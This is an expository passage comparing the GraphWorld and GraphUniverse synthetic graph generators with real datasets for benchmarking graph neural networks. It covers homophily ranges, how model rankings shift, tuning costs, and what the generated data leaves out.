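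### GraphWorld

Palowitch, Mayer and colleagues (2022), in *GraphWorld*, generate test graphs by computer. The program assigns each node to a class, then links each pair of nodes at random, with a higher probability $p$ if they share a class and a lower one $q$ if they don't. It also draws each node's features at random around a centre for its class. With $k$ equally large classes, the expected edge homophily is approximately

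$$h = \frac{p}{p + (k-1)\,q}$$

The ratio $p/q$ ranges from 1 to 10, so with five classes, edge homophily runs from 0.20, the level expected by chance, to 0.71. It cannot fall below chance because $p$ is never smaller than $q$. Matching Cora's homophily with seven equally large classes would require a ratio of about 26, which is above the maximum of 10.

Palowitch and colleagues ran 13 models on more than a million of these datasets. Model rankings changed sharply around an edge homophily of 0.5 and where nodes had few neighbours, but most of the standard datasets lie where rankings are stable. This supports the concern that scores on those datasets are a poor guide to how models perform on other graphs.

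The value 0.5 may not be a general threshold, though. The plots come from runs that varied one property at a time around a default graph with five classes, 1.75 neighbours per node and a $p/q$ of 3.98, which gives an edge homophily of 0.50 by the formula above. Palowitch and colleagues chose this default because performance there was especially sensitive to the other properties, so it is unsurprising that rankings varied most near 0.5.

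They also found that the number of nodes made almost no difference and suggested that small graphs may often be enough for testing. But their graphs had only 128 to 512 nodes, a narrow range from which to draw conclusions about graphs with millions.

Results on generated graphs still depend on tuning. When each model used the same settings for every graph, the GCN and the MLP had almost the same average ROC AUC, 71.3 and 71.5. After 100 rounds of tuning for each graph, the GCN reached 81.5, while the MLP scored 70.9.

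### GraphUniverse

GraphWorld trains and tests each model on a single graph. *GraphUniverse* (Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues, 2025) generates families of graphs in which a class keeps its meaning from one graph to the next. Each class has a fixed centre for its features, a tendency towards many or few links, and preferences for linking to particular other classes. A new graph uses some of these classes, and the program rescales the link probabilities to reach a chosen homophily. For example, with four equal classes and a target of 0.05, two nodes of the same class are about one sixth as likely to be linked as two nodes of different classes.

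GraphUniverse allows homophily well below chance. The main experiments used homophily ranges of 0 to 0.1, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.9 to 1. Graphs with the same homophily can still differ in label informativeness, because GraphUniverse varies the preferences between classes at random. Anyone studying heterophily would need to measure informativeness as well.

Models ranked differently when tested on new graphs than when trained and tested on the same graph. GIN was among the best models on a single graph but did badly on new ones. Neural Sheaf Diffusion, which learns a separate transformation for each edge, showed the opposite pattern. The new graphs may not fully explain the difference, because the models learned from 700 graphs in that test and from about 700 labelled nodes in the single-graph test.

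Van Langendonck and colleagues also changed the homophily of the test graphs by 0.1 after training. More homophily sometimes reduced accuracy for models trained on low-homophily graphs but improved it for models trained on graphs with mid-range homophily. The drop is plausible if a model has learned that neighbours usually belong to other classes.

### Real or generated graphs

Bazhenov and colleagues object to moving evaluation to generated data because they want unbiased estimates of how models perform in realistic use, and because real datasets can show that the methods are useful to industry. Palowitch and colleagues intend GraphWorld to complement real data rather than replace it. They say it can reveal when progress on the usual datasets may not carry over to others.

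The dispute depends partly on whether model rankings on generated graphs predict rankings on real ones. Van Langendonck and colleagues tested this by imitating five collections of real graphs. Among models that use the edges, rankings on GraphUniverse graphs correlated positively with rankings on the real graphs in all five cases, while rankings on GraphWorld-style graphs correlated negatively in about half. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only seven models, and GraphUniverse could imitate the range of each property, while the GraphWorld version had a single graph with average values.

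Both generators also omit important properties of real data. Once the classes and the expected number of links are fixed, each edge is essentially independent of the others, so nodes that share a neighbour are not especially likely to be linked. A node's features depend only on its own class, which rules out a task like Minesweeper, where the neighbours' features are informative even though their labels are not. The generated data also lacks faults such as duplicate articles. This makes the results cleaner, but a model's success doesn't show that it can handle messy data.

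Generated graphs are much cheaper to use than realistic datasets. GraphWorld's node-classification experiments cost less than $120, although most runs involved no tuning for the individual graph. In the 2026 comparison on GraphLand, tuning one version of GraphSAGE on a single dataset, hm-prices, took 7.6 days on a powerful graphics processor. Few researchers can spend that much computing time on every baseline, so realistic datasets may make weak baselines more common.

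Generated graphs are the better starting point for a question about one property, such as whether a new layer helps at low homophily, because researchers can keep everything else the same. They still need real data with that property to find out whether the answer matters in practice. None of GraphLand's classification datasets has homophily below chance, so they can't be used for that case.
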